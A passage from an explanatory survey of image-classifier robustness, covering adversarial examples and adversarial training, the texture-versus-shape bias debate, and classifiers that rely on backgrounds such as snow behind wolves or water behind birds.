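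The evidence indicates that neither HOG features nor a linear SVM makes a classifier immune to adversarial examples. Nobody has compared engineered and learned features fairly enough to say which are more vulnerable.

### Training networks to resist

The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mixture of the loss on ordinary images and the loss on images altered with FGSM:

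½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + η, y)

The program recalculates η as the network changes. On handwritten digits, adversarial training cut the error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise of the same size to the training images hardly helped, with errors of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. When the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

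These figures apply to one weak attack. Aleksander Madry and colleagues later trained networks against PGD, in effect asking for the weights that do best under the worst change the program can find:

min over θ of E[max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y)], with no pixel changing by more than ε

A good score against known attacks can also be misleading. Goodfellow describes defences that only hide the gradient from the attacker, a fault called gradient masking. The usual attack, which relies on the gradient, then fails, but images made to fool a different network still fool the defended one.

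Making a classifier resistant to adversarial examples usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Goodfellow compared an undefended ImageNet classifier with one defended by a method called adversarial logit pairing. If all errors were equally bad, the defended classifier was better only if at least 7.1% of the images it received were adversarial. He warned that a better attack could change this figure, and within weeks Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Anish Athalye published an attack that defeated the defence.

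Progress since then has been slow compared with the rest of image recognition. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of strong attacks with changes of up to 8/255. This was three points above the previous record, but the best classifiers get nearly every unaltered CIFAR-10 image right. They estimated that accuracy would plateau at about 90% with larger networks and more data, and that reaching this level would be impractical. People would also reach only about 90%, because some of the attacks change an image so much that the original label no longer fits.

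Vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text, have the same weakness. Many of them use CLIP to process images, so an attack on CLIP can affect all of those that do. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) showed that barely visible changes to an image could make such models produce text chosen by the attacker. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version they had trained on adversarial images, without retraining the rest of the model, the models resisted most of these attacks but performed somewhat worse on ordinary images.

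### Attacks outside the laboratory

An attacker in the real world often cannot control individual pixels. A camera sees an object from changing distances and angles, which can spoil a carefully calculated pattern. In OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs*, a network labelled an altered photograph of a cat "desktop computer", but labelled it a cat again when the researchers enlarged it by a factor of 1.002.

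Photographing or rescaling an adversarial image does not reliably stop it from fooling a classifier. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) reports that a large share of adversarial images still fooled an ImageNet classifier when it received them through a phone camera. Researchers at OpenAI made sturdier examples by designing them to survive changes of scale. Other researchers fooled classifiers with altered stop signs. All of these were research demonstrations.

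Goodfellow used the term "toy game" for the usual contest, in which an attacker may change each pixel by no more than ε. He considers it valuable for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but not a current security problem for most practical purposes. A real attacker has no reason to keep the change invisible. He prefers to define adversarial examples more broadly, as any input designed to cause a mistake. His example is a photo he took of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading image model described only as "material".

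Under that broader definition, attacks on deployed image classifiers are older than AlexNet. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers began putting their messages inside images in 2005, where text filters could not read them. When email providers responded with programs that extract text from images, the spammers added random noise to make the text harder to extract. Developers then trained classifiers to detect such images from simple visual features. The spammers didn't need gradients, and their changes were easy to see.

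More recent evidence is similar. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, examined phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector, which used machine learning to compare how web pages look. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo.

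## Texture or shape: an expectation overturned, then disputed

Adversarial examples change a network's answer while leaving the object's shape intact, which was hard to reconcile with the common view at the time that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by shape. From 2018, experiments indicated that networks trained on ImageNet relied more on texture, meaning surface patterns such as fur or elephant skin. Since 2025, other researchers have argued that the best known of those experiments was misleading.

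### Why experts expected shape

The first layer of a CNN responds to edges, and each later layer combines the outputs of the one before. It seemed natural that a network would assemble edges into parts such as wheels, and parts into objects such as cars. In a 2015 review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that later layers "detect objects as combinations of these parts". *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) called this the shape hypothesis. Visualisations of the later layers gave it some support, because they often highlighted parts of objects.

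In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) tested the idea with drawings of 61 everyday objects. Three networks trained on photographs named 80–90% of the coloured drawings correctly. Their accuracy fell by about 15 points on grey versions and by about 30 more on black silhouettes. They still named roughly 40% of the silhouettes correctly, even though these had no texture.

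The group also used nine invented shapes, each tall, square or wide and each spiky, smooth or cube-like. People group such shapes more by their spikes and curves than by their proportions. The networks' outputs mostly grouped them as people do, while HOG and other simple engineered features corresponded better to pixel overlap. Learned features therefore seemed closer to human perception than engineered ones did.

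In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) borrowed a test from child psychology. A child hears the name of a new object and then decides whether an object of the same shape or one of the same colour shares that name. Children tend to pick the object of the same shape. A network trained on ImageNet chose the shape match in 68% of trials with one set of images and 97% with another, although the preference varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. DeepMind (2017) announced that deep networks showed behaviour that psychologists had observed in humans.

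None of this evidence came from comparing shape with texture. Silhouettes have no surface texture, and the children's test compared shape with colour.

### Silhouettes with the wrong surface

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Baker, Lu and colleagues filled 40 object silhouettes with the surface textures of other objects, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball, and gave them to VGG-19, a 19-layer network. Its first answer matched the shape for five images and the texture for four. People recognised the shapes easily, but the network ranked the correct shape 209th on average among its 1,000 possible labels.

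In the original experiment, VGG-19 gave the texture's label a higher probability than the shape's for 23 of the 40 images, slightly more than half. The difference between types of object was larger, with shape beating texture for 14 of 20 man-made objects but only 3 of 20 animals. Later summaries make the result sound more one-sided. For example, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a paper from the same group, says that the networks classified such images by texture.

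VGG-19 had the correct label among its top five for 20 of 40 plain black silhouettes, so it was using some information about contours. But its mistakes included "warplane" and "studio couch" for a bear whose outline consisted mostly of straight lines. Baker and colleagues suspected that the network used short stretches of contour but not the way they fitted together.

They checked this with six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised. When they cut up the objects and rearranged the parts, the network's top five labels still included the right one for five of the six. People who saw the rearranged objects for one second named only 28% of them. The researchers then kept the overall shapes but made the edges jagged. People named 92% of these correctly, while the network got none right, and several of its guesses were curly-haired dogs.

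The experiment was small, using only six images and one network, and the jagged edges may have looked like fur as well as disrupting the contours. Still, the results for people and the network were almost exactly opposite, and the distinction between local and global shape became important again seven years later.

### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues objected that a network might fail on silhouettes and line drawings simply because they look very unlike the photographs it learned from. They wanted more natural-looking images whose shape and texture indicated different categories. To make them, they collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 close-ups of textures, covering 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. All four networks in the study classified every one of these original images correctly.

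The group then combined the pictures by style transfer, which gives one picture the texture of another. It adjusts an image until its features, as computed by a trained network, match the layout of the first picture and the overall statistics of the second, such as how often two features occur together. The best known result has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015, labelled it "Indian elephant" with a probability of 64%.

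There were 1,280 such images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. The analysis left out the 80 whose shape and texture categories matched. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture and stated that there was no right or wrong answer.

The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

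shape bias = (shape answers) / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a network gives the shape's category for 150 images out of 1,000, the texture's for 450 and something else for 400, its shape bias is 150/600 = 25%, because the 400 other answers don't count.

| Observer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
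| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Geirhos and colleagues ran two control experiments that are relevant to the later dispute. In the first, they told ten new participants to ignore shape and choose the texture, but the participants still mostly chose the shape. In the second, they used silhouettes filled with texture, much like Baker's. People again preferred shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker than with the repainted images.

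### Texture as a product of training

If texture is enough to score well on ImageNet, training does little to make a network learn anything else. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge (2019) found that texture-sized patches were enough for a high score. They built BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 in which each feature covers only a small square of the image. A BagNet can detect a patch of fur or an eye, but it can't tell whether the eye is above the mouth. The name recalls the bags of visual words used in systems with engineered features.

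Geirhos and colleagues then removed texture as a useful cue. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, so that a cat might have the brushwork of a landscape. The table gives the top-5 accuracy of networks they trained and tested on the same kind of image.

| Network | Largest area a feature can cover | ImageNet | Stylised ImageNet |
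|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | No such limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |

On ordinary photographs, a network restricted to 33-by-33-pixel squares came within 6.5 points of the full ResNet-50. On the stylised images it was 30 points behind, so recognising those images requires information from a wider area.

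Training on the stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The group made the training and test images with different style-transfer programs, so it is less likely that the network had just adapted to one program's output. Baker and colleagues had suspected that no training would make a network classify by global shape alone. The 81% result is evidence against that, though cue-conflict images don't show whether the network used the whole outline or pieces of it.

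The new training also had practical benefits. A network trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones reached 76.7% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the standard ResNet-50. Using it as the basis for an object detector raised mean average precision on PASCAL VOC 2007 from 70.7% to 75.1%.

Geirhos and colleagues attributed such gains to the use of shape, but variety in the training images may explain part of the benefit. On a benchmark of noisy, blurred and otherwise damaged photographs, the standard network had an error score of 76.7, and training on both ordinary and stylised images lowered it to 69.3. The network trained only on stylised images scored 77.3 despite its 81% shape bias. It did better than the standard network on noise and worse on most kinds of blur.

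The 2018 paper concluded that texture bias came from the ImageNet training data and was not built into CNNs. A network trained on Open Images, another large photo dataset, had a similar bias, so the cause was not unique to ImageNet.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced much of the texture bias to how developers prepare the images and what they train the network to do, which mattered more than the network's design. Developers usually train on random crops, and a small crop of a cat may show plenty of fur but no complete outline. Milder cropping raised the shape bias, as did adding blur, noise and colour distortion to the training images. Random cropping was a routine step in preparing the data, but it made texture more useful than anyone intended, as the filled borders around PASCAL's aeroplanes had done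 with another cue.

### Removing one cue at a time

For several years, researchers treated the cue-conflict images as the standard test of texture bias. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenged it in a paper whose title reverses the original, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They made three objections to the images and the way people had responded to them:

- The texture pictures contained more than texture. They kept colours and pieces of outline, such as the edges of a chair.
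- Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so evidence for the texture's category covered a larger area.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead took ordinary photographs, weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted the overall layout by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles. A 6 × 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shape, such as the contour of an ear. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, smoothing fine patterns but keeping strong edges. They removed colour by converting the images to grey.

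The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Layout shuffled | Local shape shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
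| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 kept four fifths of its accuracy when they removed much of the texture from images, but only 28% when they shuffled small tiles within each image. They concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. The network's design did not make this reliance inevitable, since a modern training recipe with more varied image alterations and longer training raised the share of accuracy kept after shuffling from 28% to 62%.

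### How far the challenge holds

The earlier control experiments support two of the three objections. Geirhos and colleagues had few natural textures for man-made objects, so they used a photograph of many bottles side by side as their "bottle texture". A network that answers "bottle" may be recognising the outline of a bottle. The networks' preference for texture also weakened when the texture was confined to a silhouette, as would be expected if covering the background had given texture an advantage. Baker's result of 23 images to 17 is consistent with this.

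The objection about icons is harder to judge. People told to choose the texture still favoured shape, but they clicked the same icons. Baker's participants wrote their answers on blank paper and had no trouble with shapes, though the images they saw contained no competing texture.

The new experiment's most serious problem is that it did not weaken the cues equally. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue remained in 800 photographs, on a scale where the original scores 1. The bilateral filter left 0.52 of the texture, while shuffling the small tiles left only 0.18 of the shape. Comparing 80% with 28% therefore compares removing about half of the texture with removing about four fifths of the shape. Shuffling also creates straight edges where the tiles meet. These edges belong to no object and may confuse a network by themselves.

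The choice of photographs probably also made the network look more robust. Most were the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. Such pictures are likely to contain several strong cues, so losing one does little harm. When the group repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the network kept on average 62% of its accuracy after texture was smoothed and 24% after local shape was disrupted. Losing local shape still did more harm, and this held for 88% of the classes, but the loss from smoothing was nearly double that in the earlier test. The selection of pictures need not explain all of this increase, since telling 1,000 classes apart is also harder than telling 16 apart. The exceptions that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, zebras and stone walls.

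The scoring rule also made the network look worse. An answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. When the group instead used the category with the highest score as the network's answer, the result for local shape rose from 28% to 36%.

Twenty people took part, and each version of a photograph was shown to four of them. That is too few for fine comparisons, but the gap between people and the basic ResNet-50 on local shape was 49 points, with a margin of error below two.

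Burgert and colleagues also removed two cues at a time. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour. This result agrees with their main one, although the experiment relies on the same filters.

### Preference and reliance are different quantities

A classifier can strongly prefer a cue that it could do without. Cue-conflict images measure this preference by testing which cue the classifier follows when two cues indicate different classes. Suppressing a cue measures how much performance the classifier loses without it.

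Suppose a classifier adds up points for each category and names the one with the most, provided it has at least 2. In photographs of cats, the fur adds 3 points to "cat" and the shape adds 2. If an image combines a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, and the skin adds 3 points to "elephant", the classifier always answers "elephant", so its shape bias is 0%. But if a filter removes the fur from an ordinary photograph of a cat, the shape still adds 2 points and the classifier still answers "cat". The classifier always follows texture when texture and shape conflict, even though it doesn't rely on texture to recognize a cat.

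The two papers also define texture and shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues count any region with uniform statistics as texture, even though it can contain many small shapes. For Burgert and colleagues, texture means repeated patterns and fine surface detail, and small contours count as local shape. A network that recognises bottles by the curve of the neck could appear texture-biased in the 2018 test and shape-reliant in the 2025 one.

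Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "texture". Both sets of results are compatible with Baker and colleagues' 2018 proposal that the networks of that period used small pieces of contour and were much less sensitive than people to how the pieces fit together. BagNet-33 does well on ImageNet using squares 33 pixels wide, but the basic ResNet-50 does badly when tiles of about that size are shuffled. So although ImageNet can largely be solved from small patches, an ordinary network doesn't necessarily solve it that way.

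### Newer networks and newer measurements

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and, unlike a CNN, can compare distant patches from its first layer. Researchers had expected this to make transformers more sensitive to shape. In the suppression test, the basic ViT performed about as well as the ResNet-50 with modern training, which suggests that training accounts for much of the difference between old and new networks. But EfficientNet, a CNN from 2019, kept only 24% with local shape shuffled, so modern training is not always enough. Some modern training also uses images with missing or mixed regions, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this may have prepared those networks for shuffled tiles.

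CLIP came closest to people on both kinds of shape and on texture, while EfficientNet was slightly closer on colour. This fits with a finding by Paul Gavrikov and colleagues (2025), as Burgert and colleagues summarise it, that vision-language models use shape in a more human way. One reason may be that the captions these models learn from usually name objects and seldom describe surfaces.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further faults in the cue-conflict images. When 88 people tried to name the shapes and textures, they agreed well about shapes but poorly about textures. When ImageNet-trained CNNs were allowed all 1,000 labels, their top prediction matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. Most predictions matched neither, and the usual score leaves these out.

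The ratio can also be misleading. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A network's shape bias can also rise because it has become worse at recognising textures.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement from 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and ten a distinctive texture, such as brain coral. The images show each cue separately. The score for a cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking:

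sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/rᵢ

If the correct label ranks first for one image and fourth for another, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. The texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the texture and shape sensitivities. For a ResNet-50 this was 0.49, almost balanced, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv2 both preferred shape.

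The new images measure how well a network does with one cue alone, not which cue it follows when shape and texture conflict, so the 0.49 doesn't refute the earlier figure. The balance between the cues also depends partly on which categories the researchers chose. Kim and colleagues judged their test partly by whether it agreed with expectations. The older images suggest that adversarial training greatly increases the preference for shape, and the group treated this as an error because adversarial training is not meant to have that effect. That is a weak reason to prefer one test to another, because expectations about shape had already been wrong once in this field.

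Their case is stronger on how cue use relates to accuracy. Studies using the older images disagreed about whether preferring shape makes a network more accurate, depending on whether they varied the network's training or its design. On the new images, more accurate networks were generally better at using both shape and texture.

Whether texture is a shortcut depends on the task. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared a standard network with a version whose filters sample a wider area, which makes it favour shape. The modified network classified 57.6% of sketches correctly, against 54.5% for the standard one. But it was far worse at telling apart dog breeds, which differ partly in their coats, with 45.0% correct against 71.5%. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on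 texture than networks for everyday photographs did, and that many medical networks depended on colour.

Sawada and colleagues still describe texture bias as inherent to convolutional networks, which neither the 2018 paper nor its critics claim.

### What experts could have known

The experts who expected networks to build up whole shapes were wrong about the networks of their time, whichever side is right about texture. They had some reason for caution. In 2015, Leon Gatys and colleagues found that a linear classifier using only texture statistics could recognise ImageNet objects almost as well as the original network. A 2016 study found that standard networks were bad at recognising sketches. Bags of visual words had worked for years without recording where features appeared in an image, and the Fisher vector classifier had identified sheep by their wool.

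These findings were scattered, whereas the shape hypothesis fit both human vision and the layered design of the networks. Its supporters also tested it, but with images that could not have revealed a preference for texture. Baker and Geirhos reached a different answer within months of each other because they put competing shape and texture cues in the same image.

By then, developers had been using ImageNet networks as ready-made features for about five years, so the correction came late. Researchers made it after noticing that published findings contradicted each other and designing experiments to settle the matter, rather than in response to a failure in use. The experiments needed new pictures and, for Geirhos and colleagues, 97 volunteers, but no access to the networks' weights.

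## Animals recognised by their backgrounds

Classifiers can rely on the scene around an animal as well as on its fur or skin. The best-known example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, made it bad on purpose to test whether explanations would lower people's trust in it. It is often misreported as a fault that surprised its developers.

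### A classifier built to fail

Ribeiro and colleagues chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a linear classifier on features from an early layer of Google's Inception, a convolutional network. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

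To explain its answers, they used LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which the same paper introduced. LIME needs only a classifier's output, so it works with any kind of features:

1. The program divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes many copies of the photograph, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. The classifier scores every copy.
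4. The program fits a linear formula that predicts the score from which patches are visible.
5. It shows the user the few patches that raise the score most.

In symbols, the fourth step looks for the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's score for an altered copy z, and z′ records each patch as visible (1) or grey (0). The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original.

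Suppose a photograph has only two patches, a dog and some snow. The "wolf" score is 0.90 with both visible, 0.85 with only the snow, 0.10 with only the dog and 0.05 with neither. The formula 0.05 + 0.80 × snow + 0.05 × dog fits all four scores, and LIME highlights the snow because its weight is larger.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's answers, eight of them right. The classifier had misidentified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, and then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations.

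| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. The cue was also large and easy to name. LIME can't reveal a cue that isn't confined to a patch, and Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro".

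The paper also reports an unplanned shortcut, in a text classifier. An SVM separated held-out newsgroup messages about atheism from those about Christianity with 94% accuracy. One of its cues was the word "Posting", which appeared almost only in the atheism messages. Its accuracy was 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects.

### Cows on beaches and wildlife at new cameras

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports an unplanned case, found by giving three photographs of cows to ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For a third photograph, also taken by the sea, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". Three photographs can illustrate the problem but not show how common it is.

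Beery and colleagues ran their main experiment on images from camera traps, which animals trigger by heat or movement. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. Biologists want to train a classifier on images from a few pilot sites and then use it elsewhere. The experiment used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest. The researchers fine-tuned an Inception network on images from ten of the sites, then tested it on images from the same sites on other days and on images from nine new sites.

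| What the network received | Error at training sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Animal cropped from the image | 8.14% | 19.56% |
| Cropped, counting a sequence as correct if any frame was | 5.52% | 12.06% |

The overall mix of species was similar at both sets of sites, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. Cropping reduced the gap from 22 points to 11, which suggests that the wider scene accounts for some of it, though cropping also makes the animal larger in the image. Errors on the crops were still 2.4 times as common at new sites. Crops keep some background, and the sites also differ in lighting and camera type (infrared or white flash).

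Beery and colleagues found that no earlier study of camera-trap classifiers had reported results for new sites. One of those studies had reported 94.9% accuracy on images from the Serengeti, but tests at familiar sites could not have exposed poor performance at new ones. Researchers still use the Southwest images to test classifiers at new sites, and *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with the Serengeti images to test whether classifiers work on another continent.

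### Swapping the background behind an object

Images from different camera traps differ in many ways besides background. To isolate the background's effect, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (*Noise or Signal*, 2020) used a standard program to trace the outlines of objects in ImageNet photographs, then cut the objects out and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They grouped the photographs into nine broad categories, such as dog, insect and vehicle, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time. For background-only images, they covered the whole rectangle around the object with repeated strips from elsewhere in the picture.

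The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 models, one trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories and the other on only the nine broad ones.

| Test images | Trained on 1,000 categories | Trained on nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on a background from its own category | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random category | 76.3% | 75.6% |

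Pasting itself lowers accuracy because it leaves rough edges. The fair measure of reliance on backgrounds is therefore the difference between the last two rows, which is 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the first network relied on backgrounds less. Training on finer categories or more images had little effect.

Networks trained only on backgrounds correctly named the category of about 40–50% of the original photographs. Part of this accuracy may come from the box covering the object, since its size gives a clue to the object's size. A network trained only on cut-out objects still classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly.

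Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network answer with the background's category. One insect background made it classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. These are worst cases, and the table better shows the effect of an ordinary mismatch. But the network needed a suitable background to classify about 35% of the original photographs correctly.

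More accurate networks did better on every version, including the backgrounds alone. Of five networks trained on all of ImageNet, the least accurate got 15.7% of the background-only images right and the most accurate got 20.6%. But a random background lowered the least accurate network's score by 13.6 points and the most accurate network's by only 7.8, so the better network got more information from backgrounds and was misled by them less often.

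### The same question asked of SIFT in 2007

Researchers had already swapped backgrounds when classifiers used engineered features. In *Local Features and Kernels for Classification of Texture and Object Categories* (2007), Zhang, Marszałek and colleagues represented each image as an unordered collection of SIFT descriptors of distinctive points, which they classified with a non-linear SVM. They used PASCAL photographs of bicycles, cars, motorbikes and people, with an easy test set and a harder one.

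Using PASCAL's boxes, the researchers separated the descriptors on the object from those outside it. In one version, they shuffled the outside descriptors among all the photographs, so that a face might get the background of a car. In another, they replaced them with descriptors from a fixed camera pointed at a natural scene.

Background descriptors alone were often enough to identify the category in the easy test set. They were much less informative in the harder one, where they were close to useless for bicycles. An SVM trained on the original photographs did much worse when it classified objects with shuffled backgrounds, but better than usual when the testers removed the background descriptors.

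Zhang and colleagues concluded that the objects mattered most, because an SVM trained and tested on object descriptors alone beat one that also had the backgrounds. But the SVM trained without backgrounds did poorly on the original photographs, which contained clutter absent from its training data. Training with shuffled backgrounds worked about as well on those photographs as training with the original backgrounds, so the researchers recommended varied, difficult training images.

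Both studies found that backgrounds predict the category and that a mismatched background causes errors. They differ on the drawbacks of a remedy. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy rose by 17.3 points on mismatched images but fell on the original photographs. The tasks are too different to show whether engineered features or learned ones rely more on backgrounds.

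Object and background were easier to separate in the engineered system because each SIFT descriptor belongs to a known place in the image. Zhang and colleagues could swap the background descriptors without editing any pixels. Features in the later layers of a convolutional network mix the object with its surroundings, so Xiao and colleagues had to edit the photographs and then account for the artefacts this introduced.

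### Waterbirds and the worst group

A high average can hide complete failure on unusual combinations of object and background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted 95% of the waterbirds onto water and 95% of the landbirds onto land. The training set has 4,795 images, in roughly these proportions:

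| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,060 | 56 |
| Landbird | 180 | 3,500 |

A classifier that used only the background would correctly classify 95% of images in these proportions but misclassify every waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore reported accuracy for the worst of the four groups as well as the average. A ResNet-50 with standard training had an average accuracy of 97.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 63.7%.

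The simplest remedy is to reweight the groups so that each has the same influence on training. One waterbird on land then counts about 60 times as much as one landbird on land. This raised worst-group accuracy to 88.0% and lowered the average to 95.1%. Another method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), reduces the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

min over θ of max over g of E[loss(θ) for images in group g]

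Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% and an average accuracy of 93.5%. With the usual settings, its worst-group accuracy was only 76.9%, because a large network can memorise every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and then no group has any loss left to reduce. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%. The 91.4% result also used an adjustment that gives small groups extra priority.

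Both methods require each training image to be labelled with its background as well as its bird, so the developer must first suspect that the background is a problem. Labels for a related attribute can still help, as Sagawa and colleagues found with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is correlated with gender. When they replaced the gender labels with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the gender labels and 37.8% for standard training.

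### Training without naming the cue

Several methods try to automatically find the images on which the shortcut fails. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong, which are likely to be those with a misleading background. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks at the same time on a similar principle, and CVaR DRO focuses training on the images with the highest loss.

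The next table combines results from Sagawa and colleagues with figures that *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) and *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) report for Waterbirds.

| Method | Images that need background labels | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 63.7% |
| CVaR DRO | None | 73.1% |
| LfF | None | 79.1% |
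| JTT | Held-out images | 86.7% |
| Reweighting | Training and held-out images | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | Training and held-out images | 91.4% |
| Retraining the last layer (DFR) | Held-out images | 92.9% |

JTT trains without background labels, but developers use background labels on held-out images to choose its settings. In Waterbirds, those held-out images are unusually helpful because Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird equally between land and water backgrounds. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) notes that none of the other datasets it uses has such a difference between training and held-out images. An ordinary developer's held-out images would be as lopsided as the training images, so JTT and DFR might do less well.

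*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* also proposes a method that needs no background labels and no retraining. The method raised a smaller network's worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, about the same as that of a ResNet-50 with standard training.

All of these methods are harder to apply when every training image shows the animal on its usual background. In a version of Waterbirds with every waterbird on water and every landbird on land, worst-group accuracy was 46.4% with standard training and 61.5% with LfF. Ribeiro's 20 photographs of wolves and huskies also had no exceptions, so reweighting them could not have helped.

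### Backgrounds in vision-language models

CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, also uses backgrounds. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal in common and uncommon surroundings, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP's accuracy drops significantly on the photographs with uncommon surroundings. The background is only part of the reason, because *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that a gap in accuracy remained even with grey backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that railway tracks led CLIP to predict "locomotive" or "bullet train" even when the object was unrelated to trains.

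Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured how recognition accuracy changes as the background becomes less related to the object. They pasted ImageNet objects onto 1,137 backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. Accuracy fell steadily for all 35 models, including CLIP, by about 9 to 19 points between the most and least related backgrounds. Six representative models, shown only the background, named the missing object in 13.3% of cases on average, with 1,000 possible answers.

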